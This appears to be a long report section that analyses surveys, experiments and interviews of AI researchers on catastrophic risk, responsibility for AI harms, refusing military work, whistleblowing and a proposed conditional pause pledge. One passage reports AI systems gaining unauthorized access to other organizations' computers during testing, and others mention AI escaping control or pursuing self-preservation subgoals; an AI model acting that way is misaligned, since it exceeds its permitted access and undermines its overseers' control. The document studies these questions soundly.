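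Grace's main defence is that people often used to say that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk, and the survey does show this to be false. A badly chosen question can exaggerate how much people worry, but it is unlikely to account for all the concern that thousands of them expressed. O'Donovan and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that the framing undermines the value of the findings.

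### Worried people and busy people

In the earlier illustrative example, 40% of researchers say the risk is high and 70% do capabilities work. Even if both figures were exact, anywhere from 10% to 40% of researchers could be in both groups. The overlap between two groups is at least the sum of their percentages minus 100 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller percentage. If fear had no connection with choice of work, the overlap in this example would be 28%. But the two are probably connected, because some people move into safety work out of fear, which would lower the overlap.

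Non-response widens the range further. Christiano guessed that a reported 40% of researchers being worried could mean a true share of anything from 30% to 50%. The overlap could then be anything from zero to 50%, even with the 70% held fixed. Combining a risk figure from one survey with a work figure from another would be even less reliable, since the respondents might be quite different people.

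Neither of the two largest surveys recorded both how likely each respondent thought catastrophe was and what kind of AI work they did. AI Impacts asked for probabilities, but a commenter on Grace's post noticed that it had not asked how much work people had done on AI safety. The UCL team asked how much of each respondent's job involved AI, and 75% said "mostly". It did not ask whether they were trying to make AI more capable, and it deliberately did not ask for probabilities of catastrophe.

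The AI Impacts figures do give a rough minimum for how many respondents saw a substantial risk but worked mainly on something other than safety. In 2023, 38% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, while at most about 10% specialized in safety. Even if every safety specialist was among that 38%, the rest would still make up more than a quarter of all respondents. Some of them surely worked on capabilities, but others could have worked on anything from mathematical theory to reading medical scans, and the survey cannot separate the two groups.

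## Surveys of whom researchers hold responsible

When surveys ask researchers whom they hold responsible for harm done by AI, the answers depend heavily on whom the question names. Researchers and risk specialists readily hold the creators of AI responsible, and most researchers say their profession should take the dangers seriously. Few surveys ask researchers what they think their own responsibilities are.

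### Creators and users

O'Donovan and colleagues were surprised that two thirds of the UCL respondents would hold the creators of AI systems responsible for the systems' effects on the world, because people who develop a technology have often found it easy to pass that responsibility to users. But when the team asked respondents what worried them most, nearly 25% of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. The team interprets these answers as treating the technology and its creators as neutral and its use as the problem. It cautiously suggests that such answers reflect a "division of moral labour" in which scientists are responsible for the research and society for its uses.

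The team contrasts worries about how AI is used with a smaller number of "reflexive" worries about the technology itself or the people behind it. The examples of reflexive worries are hype, poor performance, concentrated power, opaque models, the profit motive and the sources of training data. Together they make up at most 21% of the answers, or somewhat less if some answers fell under more than one heading. Adding bias and criticism of technology companies, which seem to belong on the same list, would bring the total to at most 28%. The contrast is therefore weaker than it sounds, because respondents worried about AI and its makers roughly as often as about its users.

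Respondents who worry about how AI is used may also blame the companies that build it. One answer that the team classed as malicious use blamed "bad actors, armed forces and profit-hungry corporations", and some of those corporations presumably build the AI they use. Karanam, who did most of the coding, noticed that few respondents described a specific use, and that the word "misuse" often leaves unclear who is responsible. If a company sold hospitals an unreliable diagnostic chatbot, a respondent might call this misuse and blame the company entirely.

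A researcher can worry most about users and still hold creators responsible without contradiction. Several parties can be responsible for the same harm, so blaming a fraudster who clones a voice does not excuse the company that released the cloning tool without safeguards. Expecting misuse can even be a reason to demand more of creators, since they can prepare for harm they foresee.

A strict division of moral labour, in which society alone is responsible for how AI is used, is harder to reconcile with the survey result. AI has most of its effects when people use it, so under this division its creators would not be responsible for most of the "real-world impacts" in the UCL statement. The two thirds who agreed with the statement therefore either rejected the strict division or counted companies that deploy AI among its creators. They could still accept a looser version, in which scientists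 are mainly responsible for research and society is mainly responsible for use.

About 900 answers mentioned some kind of bad use, and about 1,400 respondents did not agree that creators should be held responsible. The published results don't show how many people were in both groups. The overlap could be anywhere from zero to all 900, and would be about 600 if the two attitudes were unrelated. O'Donovan and colleagues compared respondents' worries by gender, sector, optimism and views about AGI and the public, but not by their answers about responsibility.

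Other survey findings give some support to the looser division. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation reports that researchers want the public involved "downstream, not upstream", which suggests that they would welcome public debate about how people use AI but prefer to decide for themselves what to build. Anyone who thinks scientists should make that decision has reason to accept that they are responsible for it too. The centre also reports that researchers' views about responsibilities diverge, so a single division of labour is unlikely to describe them all.

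Most respondents did want limits on the data companies use to train AI. Only one in four thought companies should be free to train models on any publicly available text or images, while more than 65% wanted companies either to get creators' permission or to let creators opt out. Researchers in industry were almost as likely as academics to favour requiring explicit permission (43% and 47%). But the question was about companies, so a university researcher could favour strict rules without accepting any limit on their own work.

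### Developers, governments and the public

The risk specialists in the Delphi study gave users much less responsibility than a strict division of moral labour would. They rated seven kinds of actor for each of the 24 risks, on a scale from 1 ("not at all responsible") to 5 ("primarily responsible"). They rated each actor separately, so several could receive the top score for the same risk.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports experts' median ratings of responsibility, which were 4 or 5 for developers of general-purpose AI on nearly all the risks, and for governments, regulators and standards bodies on most of them. The experts considered users at most moderately responsible. People affected by AI without necessarily using it, such as employees whose managers rely on it, usually scored 2 or 3. Yet the experts considered users and affected people the most vulnerable.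 One expert argued that affected people lack the power to reduce the risks, and that holding them responsible could add to the harm.

The experts agreed especially strongly that developers are responsible for risks from malicious use, even though someone else does the harm. One compared AI to social media, where individuals are responsible for sharing false information but platforms are in the best position to stop it. The study's organizers give a practical reason for holding developers responsible. The same model could help someone attack a computer network, spread disinformation or design a weapon, so one safeguard in the model could reduce several risks at once.

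It is less clear what kind of responsibility the experts had in mind. The organizers defined it as a combination of obligation (how far an actor should take the lead), capability (whether it has the skills and resources) and causal influence (how much it contributes to the harm). A rating of 5 might mean that developers have a duty to act, or mainly that nobody else has the expertise. The definition leaves out blame and compensation, so the ratings mostly concern who should prevent harm, whereas the UCL phrase "held responsible" suggests paying or taking the blame afterwards.

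Few of the experts worked at frontier labs, so the high ratings for developers mainly reflect what outsiders expect of the labs. The ratings for governments may be closer to self-assessment, since the organizers recruited specialists in AI governance as well as technical researchers. One expert thought governments and regulators were more responsible than private companies because protecting the public is ultimately their job.

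Some AI researchers have been less keen to involve governments. In May and June 2022, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, surveyed specialists in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI concerned with human language. 41% agreed that governments should regulate the development and deployment of NLP systems. The team meant the statement to cover any regulation, though some respondents said their answer would depend on the details. The survey came before ChatGPT, and opinion may have changed since.

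The actors in the Delphi study were institutions or broad roles, so a high rating for "general-purpose AI developers" doesn't show how much responsibility falls on a company's directors and how much on an engineer who trains its models.

### Researchers as a profession

Michael and colleagues asked more directly about individual researchers, to find out how far respondents held them responsible for other people's misuse of their systems. In their survey, 59% agreed that it is unethical to build and publicly release a system that "can easily be used in harmful ways". Unlike the UCL statement, this one describes something many respondents could do themselves, since academics often release code and models.

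The results cover 327 people, about 5% of those who qualified by co-authoring at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. The team advertised the survey on Twitter, through mailing lists and at a conference, and 58% of respondents were in the United States. The survey had no neutral option, so the 59% includes people who leaned only slightly towards agreement. The figure leaves out anyone who called the question ill-posed, felt too poorly informed to answer or preferred not to.

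Women were much more likely than men to agree (74% versus 53%). Respondents guessed, on average, that 57% of their colleagues would agree. Researchers evidently knew that the field was divided over its responsibility for misuse, so someone who released a risky system could expect many colleagues to disapprove and many others to see nothing wrong with it.

The statement's wording combines building a system with releasing it, but at a large company different people may do each. An engineer could agree with the statement and still think it applies only to the managers who decide on the release. The statement also doesn't cover a dangerous system that a company keeps for its own use.

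The survey offers slight evidence that concern about AI's future goes with a stronger sense of responsibility. Respondents who thought AGI should be a priority for NLP researchers also tended to call it unethical to release easily misused systems. But the broader pattern of opinions that included these two views accounted for only 5.5% of the variation in the survey's answers. Some respondents raised responsibility themselves when Michael and colleagues asked whether decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war. They objected that AI does not make its own decisions, because everything it does results from people's choices about its data, design and use. On this view, people would be responsible for any AI catastrophe, and researchers could be among them.

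A later survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), asked more directly about catastrophic risk and researchers' responsibility. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at NeurIPS, and 111 responded (about 10%). Of these, 77% agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks". The table gives the overall share who agreed with this and four other statements, and each group's average on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

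| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
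| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

All three groups tended to agree that researchers should be concerned, but only the safety researchers clearly rejected the idea that the risks are overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them must have agreed with both statements, since 77% and 43% add up to 120%. These people may think that the public debate exaggerates the danger but that experts should still monitor it. Being "concerned" therefore need not involve changing jobs, doing safety work or even believing that the risk is large.

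The differences between the groups are based on very few people's answers. Every average for the safety researchers is a multiple of one seventh, which implies that only seven of them answered. The industry averages fit a group of 14. Most of the safety researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship programme that also supported Field's study, so their answers may reflect one small community. They had also chosen to work on AI safety, so they could be expected to think the risks are serious. More surprisingly, the industry group disagreed most strongly with the claim that safety work wastes time, but 14 people are too few to show what industry thinks.

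Field also asked how well respondents knew several ideas from AI safety. One was "instrumental convergence", the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as staying switched on, whatever their final aims. About 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. Those who knew more about it were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), accounting for about 5% of the variation in answers. The difference was larger for "scalable oversight", methods for supervising AI systems that become more capable than people. Among respondents familiar with it, 15% thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

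Field suggests that some researchers may doubt the risks because they do not know the research, not because they reject its arguments. It is equally possible that worry leads people to read more about AI safety, and safety researchers' jobs involve both. Field's experiment gives the first explanation little support. Respondents read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three warned about dangerous technology, and the fourth was a news article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. None of the texts changed opinions much. But a few minutes of reading is a weak test, and only 87 people got past this part of the survey, about 22 per text, so Field could have detected only a large effect.

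Some respondents saw future AI as a tool that people can control, and others saw it as an agent that may develop drives of its own. This difference may influence whom researchers hold responsible. If AI is only a tool, it is natural to blame the user for harm. If it can act against the wishes of everyone involved, there may be no user to blame, and attention turns to the people who built it. Field did not ask about blame, so this is a guess. It would help explain why the UCL respondents, few of whom worried most about AI escaping control, wrote so often about misuse.

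### The respondent's own work

None of the statements about responsibility described so far contains the words "I" or "my work". Respondents could answer even the statements about researchers as a profession while thinking mainly of their colleagues. Few surveys of AI researchers seem to include questions about the respondent's own duty, and the NLP statement about releasing systems is one of the closest substitutes.

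A 2018 survey of programmers suggests that a more personal question could produce quite different answers. The programming website Stack Overflow surveyed about 100,000 people, and according to Computer Weekly's *What would coders do in ethical grey areas?*, 79% felt obliged to consider the ethical implications of code. But when asked who was responsible if someone used code for unethical purposes, just under 20% chose the programmer who wrote it, while 57.5% chose upper management and 22% chose the person who had the idea.

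These answers can both be true, since programmers can have a duty to think about the consequences of their code while their managers deserve most of the blame for misusing it. The three shares also add up to about 100%, which suggests that respondents had to pick one answer and couldn't say that programmers and management share the blame. Still, most respondents accepted a duty to consider ethics, and far fewer chose the programmer when they had to name one responsible party.

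The same survey asked who was primarily responsible for considering the consequences of AI. Computer Weekly's *Coders feel responsible for impact of artificial intelligence on society* reports that 47.8% chose the people creating the AI, 27.9% a government or other regulator, 16.6% prominent industry leaders and 7.7% nobody. The headline overstates this result because the respondents were programmers of all kinds, and those who did not build AI were assigning the responsibility to others. Most UCL respondents worked mainly on AI, but they too could have had other people in mind.

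The UCL respondents may well have pictured companies. People commonly say that OpenAI or Google created a model, though hundreds of employees may have worked on it. "Held responsible" also brings to mind lawsuits and fines, which usually fall on companies. Most of the respondents worked at universities, and a majority thought the technology industry had too much influence over research priorities, so agreeing with the statement could have been a way to criticize industry. But the statement refers to "people", and respondents who train large models for a living would have found it hard to exclude themselves.

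After reports that AI systems had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computers during testing, YouGov asked the British public who was most responsible for such incidents, with companies and individuals as separate answers. Most respondents (56%) chose the company that built and deployed the AI, while 14% chose the individual researchers or engineers, 8% chose government or regulators, and 7% chose the company whose systems the AI had entered. Researchers may divide responsibility differently, because they know how much freedom engineers have in their work. But if they divide it as the public does, most of the UCL respondents who agreed were thinking of employers.

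A survey could test this by giving random groups of AI researchers different versions of the UCL statement. The first group would see a statement that companies should be held responsible for the effects of AI systems, the second a statement that the researchers who trained the systems should be, and the third the statement "I should be held responsible for the real-world impacts of the systems I help to build". If agreement were much lower in the third group than in the first, it would mean that researchers do not accept for themselves much of the responsibility they assign to creators.

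## Surveys of willingness to refuse work or speak out

Respondents can agree that AI's creators are responsible without having to act on it, so some surveys have asked what people would do about work they object to. In the autumn of 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked conference authors this question. Nearly a third said they would resign or threaten to resign if their organization decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. This is still the most complete survey of its kind. No large survey appears to have asked researchers whether they would refuse capabilities work because of existential risk, so most of the evidence on refusal concerns military projects.

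### Three kinds of military work

The team contacted 3,030 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and 524 (17%) responded. Each respondent saw two of three military uses of AI, chosen at random, so roughly 350 people judged each use. They rated how strongly they supported or opposed other researchers in their country working on each use, from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support). The team then asked those who opposed a use what they would do if their own organization took on such work.

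| Military use | Average rating | Strongly opposed | Opponents who would do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal autonomous weapons | −1.3 | 58% | Under 1% |
| Surveillance for intelligence agencies | −0.3 | 20% | 3.5% |
| Logistics | 0.5 | 6% | 7.5% |

Of those who opposed weapons research, 75% said they would avoid working on it, and 42% said they would resign or threaten to. Those who would resign or threaten to made up 31% of all respondents, which implies that about three quarters of respondents opposed the research. A quarter of all respondents said they would speak out in the media or online. For each of the three uses, most opponents chose quieter steps, such as avoiding the project, raising their concern with a superior or signing a petition.

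The 31% figure is a poor forecast of how many people would leave. It combines resigning with threatening to resign, and an employee can withdraw a threat. Respondents were also more likely than non-respondents to work in universities, where few people expect to be told to build a weapon, so academics could say they would resign without expecting to have to.

Respondents' objections depended heavily on what the software would do. They placed relatively little trust in their countries' militaries, yet on average they very weakly supported other researchers writing logistics software for those militaries. An engineer who makes a language model cheaper to train is more like the logistics programmer than the weapon designer, because any harm is several steps away and most uses of the work are harmless or good. Strong opposition to weapons therefore doesn't show that researchers would refuse ordinary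 capabilities work, even if they think its consequences could be far worse.

Refusing work is also harder when that work is the company's main business. A large technology firm with one military contract can move an unwilling engineer to another team. At a frontier lab, many technical jobs contribute to the same few models, so avoiding capabilities work may mean changing profession or moving to one of a limited number of safety jobs.

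### Publication review and safety research

Zhang and colleagues also found that 59% of respondents agreed that machine learning institutions should practise pre-publication review, in which researchers have serious, informed discussions about the ethical implications of publishing before they publish. Only 20% agreed strongly. OpenAI had recently made the subject controversial when, fearing malicious use, it first released only a small version of its language model GPT-2 and held back the full model for eight months.

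Respondents generally supported both review of research and openness about its methods. Each respondent considered three of seven parts of a research project, such as its code or training data, and said how often researchers should share them. Of those asked about a high-level description of the methods, 84% said researchers must share it every time, compared with 22% of those asked about the trained model. If the groups who saw each question were alike, at least 43% of respondents wanted institutions to review research for possible harm and also thought that every paper must outline its methods. Under that view, reviewers could delay a model's release or keep its details private, but could not prevent a dangerous idea from being published. Answers did not differ significantly between universities and industry.

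In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, 68% of respondents wanted the field to give AI safety a higher priority. The figure was 49% in the 2016 AI Impacts survey, but Zhang and colleagues used a different definition of AI safety, and they warn that this may account for some of the rise. They defined it as making systems "more robust, more trustworthy, and better at behaving in accordance with the operator's intentions". Much commercial engineering would fit that definition, since customers also want products that are reliable and follow instructions. Respondents who supported more safety research were more likely to support pre-publication review, as were those who knew more about AI safety.

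Later surveys by AI Impacts and by Michael and colleagues also covered safety research and the release of risky systems, but their questions were about what society should do or what is right, not what respondents would give up. Nobody appears to have put Zhang and colleagues' questions about resigning to a large sample of conference authors since, so the latest such answers are seven years old and predate ChatGPT.

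### Defence work at US companies

A survey in spring 2020 reached people closer to these decisions. *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) reports how AI professionals at US companies felt about projects paid for by the Department of Defense. The researchers, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which studies technology and national security, used LinkedIn to find people with AI skills at companies in six metropolitan areas and emailed about 4,000 of them. Only 160 (4%) answered, and many of those skipped some questions. Removing references to defence from the invitation made no noticeable difference to the response rate, which is some evidence that the subject was not putting people off.

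Of those who answered CSET's general question, 38% felt positive about working on a defence-funded AI project, nearly 40% were neutral and fewer than a quarter felt negative. Public protests had suggested that such people were hostile to military work. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Even thousands of signatories can be a minority, and the same applies to the later letter urging limits on military AI, described in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

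The CSET team then gave each respondent one of five hypothetical contracts, chosen at random, and asked how willing they would be to work on it. Two contracts would use machine learning to predict extreme weather for disaster relief, one in the United States and one with its allies. Two would give soldiers augmented reality headsets, one for US forces alone and one for US forces together with allies. The fifth would improve the department's office administration. Willingness was 86% for US disaster relief and 81% for the allied version, but 42% for the US battlefield project. Whether allies took part made no significant difference.

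Each of these percentages comes from only 19 to 27 people. The 42% is eight people out of 19, and from sampling error alone the true figure could be anywhere from about a quarter to nearly two thirds. The broader contrast between humanitarian and battlefield work was statistically significant, and it matches what Zhang and colleagues found with a much larger sample.

Asked to give the most convincing reason to accept defence work in their own words, about 65% of respondents mentioned doing good, often for their country, and 40% mentioned research opportunities or funding. Asked for reasons to refuse it, 59% mentioned fear of doing harm. When respondents chose from a list instead, they most often picked "interesting problems" as a benefit and discomfort with how the defence department might use the work as a drawback. Fewer picked peer disapproval or low prestige as drawbacks.

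Respondents' existing attitudes affected which arguments they found persuasive. Of those who already felt positive about defence work, 40% said a greater threat from foreign adversaries would make them more willing to do it, compared with 9% of those who felt negative. Administrative or non-combat uses appealed more to those who felt negative (45%, against 25% of those who felt positive). The argument that a rival will gain an advantage, which people also make about frontier AI, seems to persuade mainly those who were already willing. The department had adopted ethical principles for AI shortly before the survey, but two thirds of respondents knew nothing about them, and more than half said the principles did not change their willingness.

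Few respondents said they would protest. If their employer bid for the contract described, 36% would express interest in joining the project, 24% would do nothing and 20% would avoid working on it. The least popular responses were taking part in a public protest, speaking out publicly against the bid, and resigning or threatening to. A much larger share of respondents in the earlier survey, 31%, would resign or threaten to, but the scenarios differed. A headset for soldiers is less alarming than the earlier survey's weapon that chooses its own targets, and bidding for a contract is less final than deciding to do the work. The respondents in the later survey also worked for companies, most of them very large, and could picture what they would lose by resigning.

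Other answers help explain why employees might do work they have doubts about. Almost all said they regularly thought about the possible consequences of the technology they worked on, but only 17% always knew who was funding their projects, and only 46% thought their views counted in company decisions about funding. More than three quarters trusted their own employer to develop AI in the public interest, although only a minority said the same of US technology companies in general. Since 62% worked at companies with more than 10,000 employees, many must have trusted the kind of company that other respondents distrusted. Employees who trust their employer have less reason to refuse an assignment, even if they worry about the industry.

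CSET got similar results when it asked who should be responsible for reducing the harm done by new AI technologies. Of the 62 people who answered, nearly all named national governments and 91% named companies. Most also named individual researchers, but ranked them as the least responsible of the actors they had chosen.

*Exploring the Civil-Military Divide over Artificial Intelligence*, from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, surveyed technology workers about military projects. CSET later compared this survey with its own and reported that most technology professionals in both were comfortable with defence work, though their answers varied with how the military would use the results. In CSET's survey, 64% were willing to work on the hypothetical contracts, but the largest group was neutral on the general question, so "most" describes the first result better than the second. Two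 of the five contracts were for disaster relief, so the 64% depends partly on the mix of projects.

### What people predict and what they do

Survey answers about resigning or speaking out are predictions, and people are bad at predicting their own courage. The psychologists Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul Van Lange measured the size of this error in *To Defy or Not to Defy* (2012). At a university in Amsterdam, an experimenter told students about an earlier sensory deprivation study that had caused panic and hallucinations. He then asked each of them to write an enthusiastic statement that encouraged fellow students to take part in a new version and left out the ill effects. He left each student alone for several minutes in another room, which contained a computer, forms for reporting unethical research to a university committee, and a box for them.

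The researchers described the same situation to a separate group of 138 students and asked them what they would do and what the average student at their university would do.

| Response | What 149 students did | What others predicted for themselves | What they predicted for the average student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey and write the statement | 76.5% | 3.6% | 18.8% |
| Refuse | 14.1% | 31.9% | 43.9% |
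| Report the study | 9.4% | 64.5% | 37.3% |

Nearly two thirds expected to report the study, about seven times the share who did. The predictors correctly expected less of the average student than of themselves, but still overestimated the share who would report by a factor of four. The two groups were different people, so the experiment does not show how many individuals failed to act as they had predicted. But both groups came from the same student population, and chance cannot plausibly explain a difference this large.

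Someone who reads a description only has to decide what would be right. A student in the laboratory also had to disappoint someone with some authority who was waiting for the statement, without time to think it over or ask a friend. Reporting was easy in other respects, since students could do it anonymously and had no job or salary to lose.

The seven-to-one ratio can't be assumed to hold for AI researchers. They may have months to decide, can talk to colleagues, and can see whether others are protesting, which could make them more likely to act than the participants in Amsterdam were. They also risk far more, including their income, company shares and, for some, the right to stay in the country. Still, the experiment gives good reason to treat Zhang and colleagues' figure of 25% who would speak out publicly as an overestimate, and to be particularly doubtful of the finding that under 1%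 of those who opposed weapons research would do nothing.

### Surveys of people inside the labs

Employees asked what they have already done don't have to predict their own behavior, though they may misremember or flatter themselves. For frontier labs, the important questions are whether staff have had a safety concern, whether they raised it, whom they told and what happened next. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that campaigns for better protection of AI employees, has designed an anonymous survey on these subjects with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. The survey is open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It covers what concerns staff could raise, how companies evaluate those concerns, which channels exist for raising them and what stops people from using those channels.

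AIWI has promised a report, but no results appear to be public yet. They will need careful reading, because an organization that campaigns for whistleblowers will most easily reach employees who already sympathize with its cause, and people with a grievance have more reason to answer. AIWI also has to confirm that respondents work at the labs without finding out who they are. It plans to do this by controlling where it distributes the link, asking trivial questions that only insiders could answer, and removing suspicious responses. AIWI promises "no metadata collection" in its privacy notice, but mentions monitoring "metadata on survey completion" when explaining these checks. This contradiction might well deter nervous employees from taking part.

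Companies can make such research harder. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that AIWI asked one technology company's employees whether they would support internal channels for whistleblowers. According to AIWI, an AI company responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter. Other labs have published whistleblowing policies and supported legal protections, such as those in California's SB 53. If the companies most hostile to dissent also discourage their staff from answering surveys, the results will make the industry look more open than it is.

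Without such data, people may rely on a poll with a striking headline. In October 2026, Movchan Agency announced on its blog that 82% of people building AI had stayed silent about a safety concern. Mousicos (2026) reported the results for the technology site Tech.co in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*. Of the respondents, 54% said they had stayed silent more than once. When asked why, 42% mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% fear of losing their shares in the company.

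The survey question was broader than the headline. Respondents counted as silent if they had stayed quiet in an internal meeting about a concern over safety, capability or accuracy because speaking felt professionally risky. The 82% would include both a programmer who once let a manager exaggerate how well a chatbot answers billing questions and someone who hid evidence that a model could help make a biological weapon. The figure also doesn't measure how often people did speak, so an engineer who raised nine concerns and kept quiet about a tenth would count as silent.

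"AI workers" is just as vague, since it could mean people who train frontier models or anyone at a company that sells software with an AI feature. Pollsters often find respondents through online panels that pay members for each survey they complete, and some members will claim whatever job qualifies them. To interpret the 82% figure, a reader would need to know how Movchan found its respondents, how it checked their jobs and how many there were. The margin of error would be about 11 percentage points with 50 respondents and about two with 1,000. Even a sample of 1,000 would reveal little about frontier labs if most respondents had never worked at one.

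An agency that publishes a survey on its own blog may hope for press coverage, and a figure of 82% attracts more coverage than one of 28%. That is a reason to look for the full questionnaire, though it isn't evidence of dishonesty. According to Mousicos, 72% of Movchan's respondents would support a memorandum on pausing AI capability, whereas in 2023 only 35% of AI Impacts' respondents preferred slower progress. Opinion may have changed in three years, the two surveys may have reached different kinds of people, or a "memorandum" may have sounded like a small commitment. The poll also can't show that AI companies are unusual, because it has no comparison group and employees in many industries keep concerns to themselves.

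### A pledge that depends on other people's signatures

Besides fear of retaliation, one reason to stay quiet or keep working is the belief that acting alone would achieve nothing. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a May 2026 post on LessWrong, an online forum with many readers who work on AI safety, proposed a way to distinguish this belief from a lack of concern. It suggests first surveying frontier lab employees on whether they would sign a conditional pledge, then collecting signatures if enough seem willing. Each signatory would promise to stop working on AI capabilities for at least *K* months if at least *N* employees at every frontier lab did the same. The post does not specify either number. To keep the promise, signatories could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research.

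Suppose *N* is 100 and *K* is three. The post lists seven labs: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. If 400 people sign at each of six labs and 99 sign at the seventh, all 2,499 keep working. When one more person at the seventh lab signs, the pledge binds all 2,500. Until then, a website would show how many people had signed at each lab but hide the names of the labs and signatories.

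Economists call such an arrangement an assurance contract, and crowdfunding websites use the same principle when they charge backers only if a project reaches its target. It would help an engineer who would give up three months' pay for a three-month pause at every lab but thinks her own absence would make no difference. If she stopped work by herself, she would lose her pay without getting the pause, whereas if she signed, she would lose pay only if the pause happened.

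The arrangement still leaves people tempted to let others sign. If the engineer expects her lab to reach 100 signatures without her, she can have the pause and keep her salary by not signing. Her signature decides the outcome only if the count would otherwise stop at 99. Signatories also have no legal obligation to keep their word, and each knows that the others might break theirs. The pledge could also reach its threshold without stopping much capabilities work, because safety researchers could sign while giving up almost nothing. Organizers would have to check what signatories do as well as where they work.

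The threshold must be met at every lab, so the lab with the least willing workforce determines whether anything happens. The post's author acknowledges that Chinese researchers may face more government scrutiny and consequences beyond losing their jobs, and asks whether a version without them would be worthwhile. In the United States, a foreign researcher on an H-1B work visa who lost their job would have 60 days to find another sponsor. The author also acknowledges that any way of confirming a signatory's work email address risks alerting the employer. One commenter doubted that a walkout would slow progress much if capabilities depend more on computing power and data than on researchers. The author replied that the labs still need their researchers, but agreed that the time when a walkout could have a major effect may be ending.

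Neither the survey nor the pledge appears to have gone ahead. The author could not lead the project and offered it to anyone willing to take it on. The letter that lab employees published in July 2026 was easier to sign. It called on the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development (Fortune, 2026), a request that does not commit signatories to stop working under any conditions.

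The proposed survey could still distinguish researchers who keep building because others do from those who think building is right. Only the first group should be much more willing to stop if everyone else stops too. The post argues that even a failed pledge would strengthen the case for regulation by showing that researchers are reluctant to act. But a low count could also mean that few employees had heard of the pledge, that they feared exposure, or that they did not want a pause. The last explanation is plausible, since few of AI Impacts' respondents in 2023 wanted a sharp slowdown, even one that applied to everyone.

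## Interviews with AI researchers about risk and their own work

Interviews reveal the reasons behind an opinion better than most surveys do, because interviewers can ask researchers to explain their answers. They are much worse at showing how common each reason is. Interviewers often choose people for what they know, and most of the people they invite may decline, so a reason that comes up in six of 25 interviews may be rare in the field or almost universal. Interviewees may also keep quiet about reasons that would embarrass them.

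Interviewers seem rarely to have asked researchers who fear an AI catastrophe about their own part in the risk. The closest evidence comes from interviews about catastrophic risk, which include little about the researcher's own work, and from interviews about researchers' work, which mostly cover less severe harms.

### Fear of automated AI research

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with researchers about AI systems that could do AI research themselves. If such systems could design better successors, and those successors could do the same, progress might become too fast for people to control. The team invited 182 researchers and, in August and September 2025, interviewed the 25 who agreed. Seven were research scientists at frontier labs, four had left such jobs, nine were academics, and five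 worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, raised in 18 interviews, was that it would amplify every other danger. Seventeen interviewees feared that AI would advance faster than people could understand or control it. But 16 doubted on technical grounds that progress would become explosive, so at least 11 of the 20 who named the risk must have shared that doubt.

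AI researchers as a whole are probably less worried than these 25 people. The team found 15 of them through papers and workshops on subjects such as self-improving AI, and the other 10 through professional contacts and recommendations. Field alone sorted the answers into themes, an AI system classified people's positions for the charts, and nobody tested whether a second reader would have sorted the answers the same way.

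This risk is especially relevant to lab staff. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has described automating scientific discovery as one of the company's main priorities, with a plan to build automated researchers that improve AI further. An OpenAI employee who fears automated AI research is therefore afraid of something the company is trying to achieve. Only five interviewees did not name the risk, so at least two of the seven current lab researchers did. The number is probably higher, because the interviewees with little concern were mostly academics. But the study doesn't record whether the seven work on capabilities or safety, so we can't tell how many of them fear the risk while helping to build the technology.

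All the interviewees from frontier labs said they and their colleagues regularly discussed AI improving itself. One was impressed that the company's leaders "talk openly" about their worries and encourage staff to think about them. Academics described a more sceptical culture, in which raising the subject could damage a researcher's reputation. A PhD student said anyone who raised it risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and another doubted that most AI researchers think about the problem at all.

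*What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) lists three explanations that interviewees gave for this divide. The first is that people who believe in the technology tend to leave universities for the labs, which offer higher salaries and larger research budgets. The second is that lab staff have watched their own systems exceed expectations. The third is that AI companies depend on investors and so have a strong incentive to exaggerate what their systems can do. The first two explanations imply that lab staff sincerely expect rapid progress, while the third suggests that some of the talk about it is marketing. Because the interviewees spoke anonymously and were not selling anything, marketing is a weaker explanation for what they said in these interviews.

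Lab staff could describe their workplace as open about AI risk and still keep quiet about specific concerns with their own projects. An employee can easily ask whether AI might one day improve itself when the chief executive raises the same question. It is much harder to argue that the company should not train its next model, because that challenges a decision managers have already made.

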